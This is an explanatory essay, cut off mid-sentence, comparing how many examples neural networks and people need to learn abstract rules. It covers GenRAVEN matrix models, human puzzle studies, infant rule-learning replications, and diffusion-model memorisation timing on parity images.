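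Of the individual panels the models generated, 34.0% of DiT-S's and 26.8% of GPT2-M's appeared in the training set, but many such matches are unavoidable. A panel with one object can take only 9 × 7 × 10 × 10 = 6,300 forms, and the training set contains 1.26 million panels. Even if only one in 20 of those held a single object, each form would appear ten times on average, so almost any one-object panel a model draws would already be in the training set.

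To distinguish memorization from coincidental matches, Wang and colleagues made a control set of 4,000 matrices per rule that no model had trained on. DiT-S's panels and single-attribute rows matched the control set about as often as the training set, so its "copies" are expected from a model that has learned what panels look like. GPT2-M's matches with the two sets rose together until about 250,000 updates, a quarter of the way through training, after which it matched the training set more often.

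The search has a limit, because it counts exact matches only. A training matrix with one colour changed would pass as new.

### Did small errors pile up?

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 completes panels well but generates whole matrices poorly because its errors accumulate. They draw on Yann LeCun's argument that autoregressive models inevitably drift, since each piece they generate may be wrong, they can't go back to correct it, and everything after it builds on the mistake. A diffusion model can still revise its earlier output. They present this explanation as worth testing but did not test it.

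The simplest form of the argument, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces to LeCun, assumes that each piece of a sequence goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, so all n pieces are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A rough check shows that this formula cannot fit both of GPT2-M's scores. To get 34.6% of whole matrices right over 81 positions, e must be about 1.3%. All nine positions of a ninth panel would then be right 89% of the time, but GPT2-M scored 62.4%. Working backwards from 62.4% gives an e of 5.1%, at which only 1.4% of whole matrices would be entirely right.

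A model generating a matrix can hardly go wrong until the third panel of each row, because many objects are acceptable before the row has to satisfy a rule. A matrix has three of these third panels, while a completion puzzle has one. If GPT2-M got each one right with probability 62.4%, it would get all three right 24% of the time. The first row is easier because any of the rules will do there, and if the model always got that row right, the figure would be 39%. The actual score of 34.6% lies between the two. So having more chances to fail may be enough to explain why GPT-2 generates worse than it completes, even if early mistakes don't make later ones more likely.

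This calculation is rough because it assumes that the rules are equally hard and that Wang and colleagues sampled from GPT2-M in the same way for both tasks, which is uncertain.

With more training data, GPT-2 got better at panel completion but worse at generating whole matrices. This is another difficulty for the hypothesis, because a larger training set should give GPT-2 more accurate probabilities for each next object, and so fewer errors to accumulate.

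In theory, errors can grow with length, though more slowly than LeCun's formula suggests. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a network that cannot reproduce the true distribution exactly with any setting of its weights. After ordinary training, the network's error, measured by a standard distance between distributions, can be larger than the best achievable error by a factor proportional to the sequence's length.

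A direct test is possible. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) ran one on an autoregressive model of stock-market messages. It let the model generate freely from 4,096 real starting points and compared the output, position by position, with the messages that actually followed. The divergence grew 3.1-fold from the first 25 messages to the last 25, and further ordinary training did not slow this growth. On GenRAVEN, an equivalent test would give GPT-2 a correct first row, then two correct rows, and measure how much better it does on the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest another check, beam search, which keeps several partial matrices going and drops the least probable, so that one unlucky choice of object need not spoil the result.

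### Choices that could move the threshold

The threshold belongs to one set of design choices, and several of them could plausibly shift it.

One is the order in which an autoregressive model writes the matrix, since Wang and colleagues tried only the panel-by-panel order. Order has made a large difference on other puzzles. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that an autoregressive model solved 9.73% of Sudokus when trained without information about the order in which to fill the cells, and 87.18% when trained with it.

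They also tried masked diffusion, in which the network learns to fill in hidden cells instead of removing noise, so it can fill them in any order. Their model solved 6.88% when it filled the cells in random order. With the same weights, it solved 89.49% when it always filled the cell where the network's first choice led its second by the widest margin. A network can evidently learn most of what it needs for a task and still fail because of the procedure used to generate its answers.

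Unit size is another such choice. When Wang and colleagues had DiT treat each panel, rather than each object, as one unit, it trained much faster but followed the rules less well.

Training length may matter as much as the number of examples. In the run with 4,000 matrices per rule, after roughly 110 passes through the data, GPT2-M's matches with its training matrices had exceeded the control. With the smallest training set, GPT-2 completed that many passes in about 25,000 of its 1 million updates. Wang and colleagues did not report whether a model could learn any rules from 400 matrices in a shorter run.

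Rounding affects only the diffusion models. Before training, Wang and colleagues divided sizes and colours by 3.5, so neighbouring sizes were only 0.29 apart. If the network's output is off by more than half of that, the size rounds to a different number, and a progression of 3, 4, 5 might become 3, 4, 6. Errors near −1 are worse because they can turn an empty position into part of an object. A diffusion model that had learned a rule but generated slightly inaccurate values would fail C3. A version that chose each value from a fixed list might pass with fewer examples.

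Temperature controls how an autoregressive model turns its probabilities into a choice. At a temperature of 1.0, the model draws at random according to those probabilities. Under greedy sampling, it always takes the most probable option. Suppose GPT-2 gives the correct shape a probability of 60%. Greedy sampling would pick that shape every time, while sampling at a temperature of 1.0 would pick it 60% of the time.

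Wang and colleagues write in the main text that GPT-2 completed panels by sampling at a temperature of 1.0, but in the appendix that it decoded greedily. If the appendix is right, GPT2-M scored 62.4% by always choosing the most probable next token, while the diffusion models' samplers are designed to draw from the full distribution of their networks' answers, including unlikely ones. Some of GPT-2's lead on panel completion would then come from the way it was sampled, and its 62.4% could not be compared directly with its 34.6% on whole matrices, which it generated by random sampling.

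## Measuring people, and deciding what counts as an example

Wang and colleagues report no human test on GenRAVEN, so there is no human score to compare with GPT2-M's 62.4% on panel completion. Other researchers have tested similar puzzles and found that people can learn abstract rules from very few examples but also get many of the puzzles wrong.

### One row to learn from

The closest match is SimplifiedRPM, a cut-down Raven's test from *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning*, which has 40 rules, the same number as GenRAVEN. The solver sees one complete row, then picks which of two others follows the same rule. For example, if shape is constant in the first row, it is also constant in the correct choice, while the wrong choice might have a constant number of objects instead. Random guessing is right half the time.

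The researchers recruited 25 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They accepted only workers with an approval rating above 95% and the site's "Masters" qualification, and they paid more for higher accuracy. Each participant read written instructions and did three practice trials, with an explanation of the rule after each one. Each then did 60 trials, drawn at random from a pool of 130, with no time limit or feedback.

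People picked the wrong row 27.0% of the time. As a rough model, suppose that people either grasp the rule or guess on each trial. Guesses are wrong half the time, so a 27% error rate would mean they guessed on 54% of the trials and grasped the rule on 46%. An ideal learner that knew the 40 rules would make hardly any mistakes.

The pool had ten trials for each of 13 pairs of rules, and the error rate varied widely between pairs. The table shows six of the pairs.

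| Rule of the sample row | Rule of the wrong choice | Errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number falls by one | Shape AND | 11% | 10 seconds |
| Shape OR | Number: third is the sum of the first two | 15% | 14 seconds |
| Constant number | Number rises by two | 23% | 6 seconds |
| Shape AND | Shape XOR | 47% | 18 seconds |
| Position OR | Position XOR | 48% | 21 seconds |
| Position XOR | Number: third is the first minus the second | 51% | 15 seconds |

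People made errors 43% to 51% of the time on four of the 13 pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and averaged 18% on the other nine. In all four hard pairs the sample row followed a logical rule, the kind that Wang and colleagues' diffusion models rarely produced. But logical rules were not always hard for people. "Shape OR" caused few errors when the wrong row followed an arithmetic rule for number, so the difficulty of a trial depends on the wrong row's rule as well as the sample row's.

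The 23% error rate for "constant number" is surprising because few rules are simpler. People also answered those trials faster than any others, so some of the errors may have come from haste. If so, more examples would not have prevented those errors.

The 27% figure is also not an average over all 40 rules. Only 13 rules ever governed the sample row, and none of them concerned size or colour. "Constant shape", the usual illustration of an abstract rule, was not among them either. The result still supports part of the 2024 claim about people. From a single row, and with no training on the other rules beyond three practice trials, people did much better than chance on most of the rules. (One neural network, trained on other rules, made about as many errors on the same trials.)

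### A new rule in every puzzle

In RAVEN, a solver sees two finished rows. Odouard and Mitchell cite the dataset creators' figure of 84% for average human accuracy. They expected the new problems they wrote by hand to be fairly easy for people, but had not yet tested anyone on them.

ARC puzzles are a harder test because the solver has to draw the answer. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave people 75 of them in a version called CogARC. The researchers chose puzzles whose rules overlapped as little as possible, each with two to six example pairs. Participants had up to three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right.

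Forty people recruited through a university job board did the puzzles for $30 while an experimenter supervised over a video call. They solved 89.5% of the puzzles. A second group, made up of 220 Mechanical Turk workers, received $5 plus 10 to 20 cents for each puzzle solved. They solved 80.1% of the puzzles they completed, with individual scores ranging from 13.7% to 100%.

Ahn and colleagues recruited 233 workers online and dropped the 13 who solved ten puzzles or fewer. This made little difference, since including those 13 would have lowered the average only to about 76% even if they had all scored zero.

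The number of attempts matters more. Ahn and colleagues compare their results with H-ARC, an earlier large study in which people solved 59.9% of ARC's training puzzles at the first attempt and 76.2% within three. Success also varied by puzzle. In the online group, 73.9% of people solved the median puzzle at the first attempt, and 12.3% solved the hardest. Anyone who quotes a human score on ARC therefore needs to specify which puzzles people saw and how many tries they had.

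Three raters judged the complexity of each rule in advance, and people struggled more with rules rated more complex (a correlation of 0.61). Grid size and the number of colours made almost no difference. An ideal learner would also struggle more with complex rules, because a puzzle with a complex rule does not necessarily come with more examples.

As the session went on, people started drawing sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. Ahn and colleagues scored each puzzle from 1 (solved at the first attempt) to 4 (never solved), and the average score worsened by 0.005 per puzzle, or about 0.4 over the full set. Tiredness during the two-hour session may have hidden some learning, but there is no sign that the earlier puzzles worked as training data for the later ones. People seem to have arrived with whatever they needed to solve the puzzles.

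People also tended to make the same mistakes. In one puzzle, which asked for the missing part of a rotated pattern, 54 people drew the right answer on their first try, but more people drew one of three wrong answers. The examples apparently led many people to the same unintended rule. Their shared inductive bias explains why they can learn from two examples and why they sometimes make the same mistakes.

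People fail some puzzles that are meant to be easy. ConceptARC has 480 ARC-style puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report that people solved 73% of them on the first attempt. They did best at cleaning up a messy picture (89%) and worst at counting (61%).

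A bias towards simple rules can make people learn more slowly than a learner with no such bias. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs had three features with two versions of each, so there were eight different bugs. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions. Participants judged 240 bugs and were told the right answer after each one.

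In the group that saw rules and exceptions mixed at random throughout, every bug appeared 30 times. By the final test, 44.4% of that group were following the rule together with its exceptions, while 30.2% were still using the rule alone. A learner that memorised the answers for all eight bugs would have made no mistakes after seeing each bug once.

### Do babies learn rules?

Adults have had decades to acquire useful biases, so babies would be a better test of how much experience rule learning requires. In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds could learn an abstract rule from two minutes of artificial speech. Some babies heard three-syllable "sentences" with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The speech contained 16 different sentences, each played three times.

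The babies then heard sentences made of new syllables, some with the familiar pattern and some with an unfamiliar one. Researchers measured how long the babies looked towards the sound. In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 babies looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar, and the average difference was about 40%. Since all the test syllables were new, the babies seemed to have learned the pattern itself.

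Later evidence is much weaker. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, combined 63 experiments on a total of 1,318 infants and found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the original experiments. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeated the 1999 study as closely as they could, using the original recordings and method. They tested 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories and found no difference in looking time.

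The largest attempt was *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), in which thirty laboratories tested 839 infants aged roughly five to twelve months and analysed data from 650. The researchers used new syllables that would sound natural in many languages, and again found no difference. Their estimate was close to zero, with a 95% range from about 3% shorter to 2% longer, far from the original 40%. Only one of 31 samples, with 15 babies, showed a reliable effect. A technical error at one laboratory doubled the length of the speech its babies heard, and they showed no sign of learning either.

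Looking time is an indirect measure, and a baby who has learned a pattern might look equally long at both kinds of sentence, so these results do not prove that babies cannot learn such rules. But they mean the 1999 experiment can no longer support the claim that people learn abstract rules from a handful of examples almost from birth.

### What counts as one example

Each SimplifiedRPM trial has one sample row and two choice rows, so it can be counted as giving people one example or three. The choice rows can count as examples because the solver knows that exactly one of them shares the sample's rule, and comparing the rows could reveal a pattern that was not obvious in the sample alone.

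The earlier trials might also have helped. Each participant did 60 trials spread over 13 pairs of rules, so they saw each pair four or five times, with about nine rows that followed its sample rule, and 180 rows over the whole session. They received no feedback in the main test, but people can learn from unlabelled rows, as GenRAVEN's networks have to. So the 27% error rate could reflect one, three, nine or 180 examples, depending on what counts as an example.

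Examples also differ in how much they contain. One CogARC puzzle requires the solver to recolour every connected group of fewer than three tiles. An example grid with six groups shows six separate decisions about whether to recolour, so a puzzle with three such grids would count as three examples or as 18. Feedback after a wrong attempt adds a little information, because it rules out one answer.

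For networks, the main ambiguity is whether to count repetitions. GPT-2 was trained on each matrix in the smallest training set thousands of times, but the usual measure of sample complexity counts that matrix once. The babies in the 1999 study heard 16 sentences three times each, which could count as 16 examples or 48. An adult solving a matrix is shown it once but can look back at it for as long as they like. Counting distinct examples measures how much information a learner received, while counting presentations is closer to measuring how much the learner processed it.

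Instructions can replace examples. When people read that one of two other rows follows the same rule as the first, they learn that there is a rule, that it applies along a row and that the other differences between the rows don't matter. A network with random weights has to learn all of this from its training matrices. The explanations after the three practice trials also showed people what sort of rule to expect.

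People also bring what they learned before the experiment. The average participant in CogARC's online group was nearly 30 and had 15 years of education. At 16 waking hours a day, someone that age has spent about 170,000 hours awake. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* calls its participants "pre-trained" through life experience. Even a seven-month-old who is awake for ten hours a day has had about 2,000 hours of experience.

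### Two rows against 14,000 matrices

The two rows a person needs are evidence within a single puzzle, whereas the more than 14,000 matrices a network needs are training that came before it, so the two numbers measure different things. The table shows both kinds of evidence for each learner, using the smallest GenRAVEN training set.

| | A person solving one matrix | A network completing one matrix |
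|---|---|---|
| Finished rows inside the puzzle | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier rows that followed the same rule | Unknown | 1,200 |
| Earlier rows that followed other rules on the list | Unknown | 40,800 |
| Other experience | Decades, plus instructions | None |
| Form of the puzzle | Pictures | Numbers for shape, size and colour |
| Score on GenRAVEN | Not reported | Failed |

Only the first line compares like with like. In panel completion, the network, like the person, sees two finished rows before it fills in the last panel. Each matrix has three rows, so the 14,000 training matrices contain 42,000 rows, or 21,000 for each of the person's two. Counting only the rows for the rule in question gives 1,200 against two, or 600 to one. Counting only the finished rows in the puzzle gives two against two. The person has an advantage in all three cases only if they solve the puzzle.

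The networks failed with 14,000, so that number also shouldn't be quoted as their requirement. Likewise, two rows is just the number a standard puzzle provides. An experiment would have to vary that number to find out how many rows people need, and none of those described above did. CogARC's puzzles have between two and six examples, but the number is fixed for each puzzle, so the effect of more examples is confounded with the difficulty of the rule.

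In Baxter's terms, a person already has much of the shared part and only has to choose a rule, while the network has to learn both the shared part and the rule. So the large ratios mostly compare a learner that has the list of likely rules with one that does not. That is a real difference between an adult and an untrained network, but it is weak evidence about which would learn faster from the same starting point.

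Some of the differences favour the network. It receives exact numbers instead of a picture, and it was trained on matrices from the program that makes the test puzzles, while a person may never have seen "shape XOR" in any form. Unlike a network, a person can also get bored or rush.

The comparison also depends on which learners are chosen. GPT2-M's 62.4% is the best completion score among several networks, while the human scores are averages, usually over people whom the researchers had screened. Comparing the best network with the average person is reasonable for some purposes, but it should be explicit. In CogARC's online group, individual scores ranged from about one puzzle in seven to all of them.

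The phrase "people can" has the same problem. On ConceptARC, the average person solved 73% of the puzzles, but for 476 of the 480 puzzles, at least one participant drew the right answer and described the intended rule. The share of these rules that "people can learn" is therefore 99% if the phrase means that somebody can, but much closer to 73% if it means that a typical person will.

### Right answers from unintended rules

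The scores so far count right answers, but a learner can reach a right answer through a rule the test's designers did not intend. Psychologists distinguish between performance, which is a person's score on a test, and competence, which is the ability the test is supposed to measure. Beger and colleagues examined both on ConceptARC, for people and for three AI models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4).

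Each model had to draw the answer and state the rule it had found. The people had taken part in an earlier study, where they also wrote down their rules, but only for the puzzles they got right. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three groups: the intended rule, an unintended rule that still fits the examples, and a rule that does not fit them.

In one puzzle, the input is a line of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often and return the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fits every example and gives the right answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary labels. Renumbering the colours could change the rule's answer even though the puzzle would look the same.

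o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it received the grids as text and could run code, slightly more than the 73% that people solved. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

If a puzzle counts as solved only when both the answer and the stated rule are as intended, multiplying these figures lowers o3's score to 55%. The human score is less certain because the researchers could not classify 18.8% of people's rules, some of which were unclear or missing. It would be 54% if all of those rules were unintended, 68% if all were intended, and about 66% if they divided in the same proportions as the classified rules. People are probably ahead on this measure, but by an uncertain margin.

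Sorting the rules involved judgement. When four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. A stated rule might also differ from whatever produced the answer, although the researchers found that the models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases they checked. People saw pictures while o3 received numbers. A person given only the numbers might have relied on the same coincidental patterns, but nobody had tested this.

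With pictures and the same tools, o3 drew only 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often found the rule but failed to draw the correct grid. Accuracy therefore understated how often o3 found the intended rule in this format, whereas it overstated this in the other.

GenRAVEN's networks cannot describe their rules in words, but well-chosen puzzles can show which rule a person or a network has inferred. Suppose both finished rows show one object, then two, then three. This fits both "number increases by one" and "the third number is the sum of the first two". If the last row starts with three objects and then four, the first rule gives five objects and the second gives seven.

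### A fair test

A fair comparison would start by giving people and networks the same GenRAVEN puzzles. People would see the puzzles as pictures and draw the ninth panel in an editor like CogARC's, while the networks would receive them as numbers, as usual. Because format matters so much, a second group of people could work from number grids and a second set of networks from pictures.

The same program would score every solver by the C3 criterion, with one attempt per puzzle. The baselines for random values and for copying the eighth panel should appear beside the results. Some puzzles should fit two rules at once, as in the example above, to show which rule each solver inferred.

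The test would then need learning curves, which show accuracy at several numbers of examples. For people, the simplest thing to vary is the number of finished rows in the puzzle, say 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each person should see each of the 40 rules only once, because the rule is no longer new after that, and different people should see it with different numbers of rows. Five row counts and 40 rules make 200 combinations. With 100 answers for each, the margin of error on a 70% score would be about nine percentage points either way. This takes 20,000 answers, or 500 people doing 40 puzzles each, which is about twice as many people as CogARC recruited online and about half as many puzzles per person.

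Networks need two kinds of accuracy curve, one plotted against the number of rows in the puzzle and one against the number of training matrices. Researchers can also plot a version of the second for people, by having some of them first do 10 or 100 practice matrices with feedback. They could then read off how many examples each learner needs to reach, say, 70% accuracy. A few trivially easy puzzles would show how many errors come from inattention, so that a 20% error rate caused by carelessness isn't mistaken for a failure to learn.

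Rubruck and colleagues have already made part of this comparison with their bugs. They trained one small network for each of their 207 participants, on the same 240 bugs in the same order. They scored people and networks the same way and plotted learning curves for both. Matching the order was important because it affected how many learned the full rule. When the exceptions became gradually more common over the session, 65.3% of people ended up following the full rule, compared with 44.4% when the mixture stayed constant. For the networks, the shares were 51.4% and 41.3%. If people had seen a helpful order and networks a random one, the comparison would have confused the effect of order with the difference between people and networks.

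However, their experiment cannot show whether people or networks need fewer examples. They chose the networks' learning rate and noise level to match people's average accuracy, which is partly why the two learned at similar speeds. The networks also received each bug as three ready-made numbers. The benefit of the helpful order depended less on the tuning, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 settings they tried. In a fair test, researchers would fix the networks' settings using separate rules before looking at any human results.

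Finally, researchers should record what each learner knew beforehand. For a network, this means its training data and whether it started from random weights. For people, it means their age and education, any earlier experience with matrix puzzles, and the exact instructions and practice trials. Even short experiences can matter. In a second experiment, Rubruck and colleagues had 1,027 people first learn either a rule about one feature or an XOR rule about two, using a different set of bugs. The helpful order then raised the share following the full rule from 41.7% to 78.8% among people who had learned the one-feature rule, but only from 51.4% to 73.4% among those who had learned the XOR rule.

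To limit the effect of people's prior experience, *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* proposes testing them on relations they are unlikely to have met. One might be "the third panel has twice as many objects as the first, minus the number in the second". If people needed only two or three rows to learn such rules, familiarity with the rules could not explain their speed. If they needed dozens, much of their apparent speed on Raven's rules would come from already knowing them.

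## Why the models need thousands: memorising overtakes rule learning

The networks in the GenRAVEN study failed with 400 matrices per rule and learned with 4,000, although an ideal learner would need far fewer than 400. A plausible explanation is that a network with a small training set starts copying its examples before it finds the rule. If so, a few examples would be enough to identify the rule, and the rest would delay copying long enough for the network to find it.

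### What a perfect fit would produce

Diffusion training teaches a network to estimate the clean example behind a noisy one. If the clean example has to come from the training set, the best estimate is a weighted average of all the training examples. Each weight is proportional to e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the example's distance from the noisy input and σ is the noise level. At high noise the weights are almost equal and the average is a blur. As the noise falls, the average approaches the nearest training example.

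Suppose the examples are black-and-white images with pixels coded as 1 (white) or −1 (black), so each pixel that differs between two images adds 4 to their squared distance. Late in the denoising, a sample is close to a new image that obeys every rule. This image differs from one training image in two pixels and from all the others in at least four, so the sample's squared distances to them are about 8 and at least 16. At σ = 0.5, the nearest training image gets at least e¹⁶ (about 9 million) times the weight of any other. The estimate that minimises the training loss is therefore almost exactly that training image, and the remaining steps turn the valid new image into a copy of it.

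Trained diffusion models do generalise, but according to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), only because their training does not reach a perfect fit.

Autoregressive models have the same problem. A perfectly fitted model predicts each next piece as often as it followed the same beginning in the training set. In a set of 4,096 random images of 36 pixels, each beginning of 12 pixels occurs about once, since 2¹² = 4,096. From roughly that point on, the training set contains only one continuation, so the model copies the rest of that image.

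Both kinds of network therefore have to learn a rule before training brings them close to the perfect fit.

### Two clocks

In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang and colleagues measured how much time a network has to learn a rule before it memorises its training examples. Their images are 6 × 6 grids of black or white pixels, split into groups of G pixels. An image is valid only if every group has an even number of black pixels (even parity). With G = 4, there are nine groups, and each must contain zero, two or four black pixels. A larger G makes the rule more complex without changing the size of the image, because each check covers more pixels.

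The researchers trained a small six-layer DiT for a million steps, using 256 images per step. Each training set held N different valid images, with N between 1,024 and 65,536. At intervals they generated 2,048 images and counted how many were valid and how many were exact copies of training images. Rule-learning time is the step at which more than 90% of the generated images are valid, and memorisation time is the step at which more than 10% are copies.

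| Pixels per group (G) | Valid images | Share of random images that are valid | Rule-learning time of the DiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 262,144 | 1 in 262,144 | About 1,000 steps |
| 3 | 17 million | 1 in 4,096 | About 10,000 steps |
| 4 | 134 million | 1 in 512 | About 100,000 steps |
| 6 | 1.1 billion | 1 in 64 | Varied; some runs never learned the rule |
| 9 or more | Over 4 billion | 1 in 16 or more | Not within a million steps |

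The size of the training set hardly affected how long the models took to learn the rule. For G = 2 and G = 3, the learning curves with 1,024 and 65,536 images were indistinguishable. Memorisation time hardly depended on the rule, but it grew a little faster than the training set, taking about 35 × N^1.14 steps for N images.

For a GPT-style network of matching size, memorisation time was about 2.1 × N^0.97 steps. With N = 4,096, the two formulas give about 460,000 steps for the DiT and 6,700 for GPT. The DiT therefore has a long period when it can generate images that are both valid and new, which Wang and colleagues call the innovation window. For G = 3, this window runs from about 10,000 to 460,000 steps.

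GPT also learns rules faster than the DiT, so it still has a short time to learn them before it starts copying. For G = 6, GPT runs took anywhere from about 2,000 to 20,000 steps to learn the rule, so some learned it after copying would normally have begun. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT memorises sooner because it is trained on exactly the same beginnings repeatedly, while a diffusion model gets each image with fresh noise every time. The GenRAVEN results fit this pattern, since GPT2-M copied 4.1% of its matrices and DiT-S copied none.

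Training doesn't stop at the rule because memorising the training images lowers the loss further. GPT's training loss measures how many bits it needs to describe a training image. A model that treats every image as equally likely needs 36 bits, one for each pixel. There are 2²⁷ valid images for G = 4, so a model that has learned only the rule needs 27 bits, a quarter fewer. A model that has memorised 4,096 (2¹²) training images needs only 12 bits, two-thirds fewer than 36.

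### How many images are enough?

Wang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the smallest training set that lets the network learn the rule before it starts memorising, though they do not calculate this themselves. The network needs about 100,000 steps to learn the rule for G = 4, so memorisation must not begin before then. Setting 35 × N^1.14, the step at which memorisation begins, equal to 100,000 gives N of about 1,100 images. The formula fitted to the G = 4 runs alone, 19 × N^1.25, gives about 950. The same calculation gives 140 images for G = 3 and 19 for G = 2, though both are far below the smallest set in the experiments.

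The results for G = 6 show how far off such an estimate can be. In the successful runs with 4,096 images, the DiT learned this rule after about 100,000 steps. With 2,048 images, memorisation should begin at about 210,000 steps, which would seem to leave plenty of time to learn the rule, yet the DiT failed with 2,048 images, as it did with 1,024.

One reason could be that the outputs start drifting towards the training images well before a tenth of them are copies. In the runs with 4,096 images, the DiT's new images were getting closer to training images from about 100,000 steps. That would make the estimate of 1,100 too low for G = 4. But the rule-learning times are rounded to powers of ten, and if the true time for G = 4 were 50,000 steps, the estimate would fall to about 590.

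Success with G = 6 also depended on luck. Two of three runs learned the rule from 4,096 images, but only one of three learned it from 65,536. Memorisation can't explain the two failures with the larger set, because according to the formula it would start at almost 11 million steps, and training ended after one million. Those runs had enough data and probably needed more steps or a luckier start. More examples give a network more time to learn the rule before it starts memorising, but they don't guarantee that it will.

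An ideal learner would need very few of these images. A random image passes all nine checks for G = 4 with probability 1/512, so each training image multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 512, and two multiply them by 262,144. Even a learner that knew only that the rule consists of even-parity checks, and not which pixels each check covers, could work out all nine from about 30 images by solving linear equations. The networks therefore need something like 1,000 images because of how they train.

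The evidence that this explanation also applies to GenRAVEN is mixed. With 140,000 matrices, GPT2-M began to match its training set more than the control set after about 250,000 steps. If that time shrinks in proportion to the training set, copying would begin after about 25,000 of GPT-2's million steps in the smallest set, which had 14,000 matrices, and this fits the explanation well. But for the DiT, the formula gives a memorisation time of about 1.9 million steps with 14,000 examples, which is longer than its entire training run.

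The formula comes from much simpler data and a network half as deep, and deeper networks memorise sooner, so this doesn't rule out memorisation. But Wang and colleagues report copying in GenRAVEN only at 4,000 matrices per rule, so nobody has shown that copying stopped the diffusion models at 400.

### Why more images delay copying

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, had already found two such times in diffusion models trained on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. The generated faces reached their best quality after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image. A model trained on 1,000 faces can therefore generate good faces without copying from about step 100,000 to about step 300,000. With fewer than about 330 faces, copying would start before quality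 peaked.

Larger training sets delay copying, and not only because each image comes up less often. Bonnaire and colleagues had the network process the entire training set at every step, so after 10,000 steps, for example, it had seen every image 10,000 times, whatever the size of the set. The delay still grew in proportion to the size of the set.

Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay through the ideal denoiser. Part of it is smooth and comes out almost the same for any large sample of faces. The rest is jagged and depends on exactly which faces are in the training set. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones, and the time needed to learn the jagged part grows with the number of images. They proved this for a simplified network with fixed random weights in its first layer. They also found that beyond a certain number of images, which depends on the network, the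 network no longer has the capacity to memorise them.

Wang and colleagues explain memorisation by the number of updates the network makes per training image. Bonnaire and colleagues explain it by the number of different examples, regardless of how often each one comes up. The two explanations predict the same thing when the number of images per step is fixed, as in most of these experiments. The test with the entire set favours the explanation by Bonnaire and colleagues.

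### How the rule forms and then gives way

Wang and colleagues also examined the DiT between the two times. Their sampler adds no randomness, so a given starting noise always leads to the same final image. All the noisy images that lead to a particular final image form its basin.

The researchers chose a training image, A, for a model with G = 3, and flipped two pixels in the same group to get a second image, B. Two flips keep the parity even, so B is valid, but it was not in the training set. Flipping just one or the other of these pixels gives C and D, which are both invalid. The four images form the corners of a square, and they mapped the basins on that square at several points in training.

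The network first learned that every pixel is either black or white. After 14,000 steps, the four basins were the same size, so the model was as likely to produce C or D as A or B. Since only one in 4,096 black-and-white images is valid for G = 3, almost everything it generated then broke the rule. By 119,000 steps, the basins of A and B had grown and those of C and D had shrunk. The basins of A and B were still equal, so the model treated an unseen valid image just like one from its training set. By 492,000 steps, the basin of A had spread into that of B, and the model was turning noisy images closer to B into A.

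Outputs went from breaking the rule to following it at almost the same point in training for all the starting noises. Copying appeared gradually, with individual outputs switching between new images and copies as training went on.

Both changes happened at intermediate noise levels, roughly from σ = 0.2 to σ = 2. A valid image is a distance of 2 from its nearest invalid neighbours and 2.8 from its nearest valid ones. At much lower noise levels, the network can identify the image without using any rule, and at much higher levels it can't distinguish neighbouring images.

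The basins also explain why a few invalid images reappear late in training. A sample on its way to A can pass close to C or D, and if the noise falls while it is there, it gets stuck. Memorisation therefore makes the model slightly worse at following the rule, as well as less original.

In GPT, the same two changes appear at particular pixel positions. The earlier pixels in each group determine the last one, so a model that has learned the rule can predict it, and GPT's error falls there first. Memorisation appears as a gap between GPT's errors on training images and on new valid ones. The gap starts at about the 11th pixel, close to the 12 pixels after which most beginnings occur in only one training image.

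The networks may not have learned parity as an abstract rule. For G = 4, only eight patterns of four pixels are valid, and each appears about 4,600 times in a training set of 4,096 images. A network could pass every test by learning those eight patterns and combining them freely. Wang and colleagues found that, up to G = 12, most of the valid groups in the generated images had appeared in the training set. They call this combinatorial creativity because the images combine familiar parts in new ways.

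### Why counting is easy and parity is hard

Larger groups make parity harder to learn, but a rule can cover all 36 pixels and still be learned quickly. Wang and colleagues tested a rule that requires exactly K white pixels in the whole image. For every K they tried from 3 to 18, the DiT learned it in about 1,000 steps, as fast as parity with G = 2.

The difference in learning time can't be due to how many bits each rule saves. About 9.1 billion images have exactly 18 white pixels, so describing one takes 33 bits with the rule, only three fewer than the 36 needed without it. Parity with G = 4 saves nine bits but took about 100 times as long to learn.

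The difference lies in the correction that each rule demands during denoising. Wang and colleagues express each rule as an energy, a quantity that is zero when an image obeys the rule and positive otherwise. The denoising moves the pixels in the direction that lowers it. With pixels xᵢ coded as 1 or −1, an image with K white pixels has a sum of 2K − 36, so the energy of the counting rule can be written as

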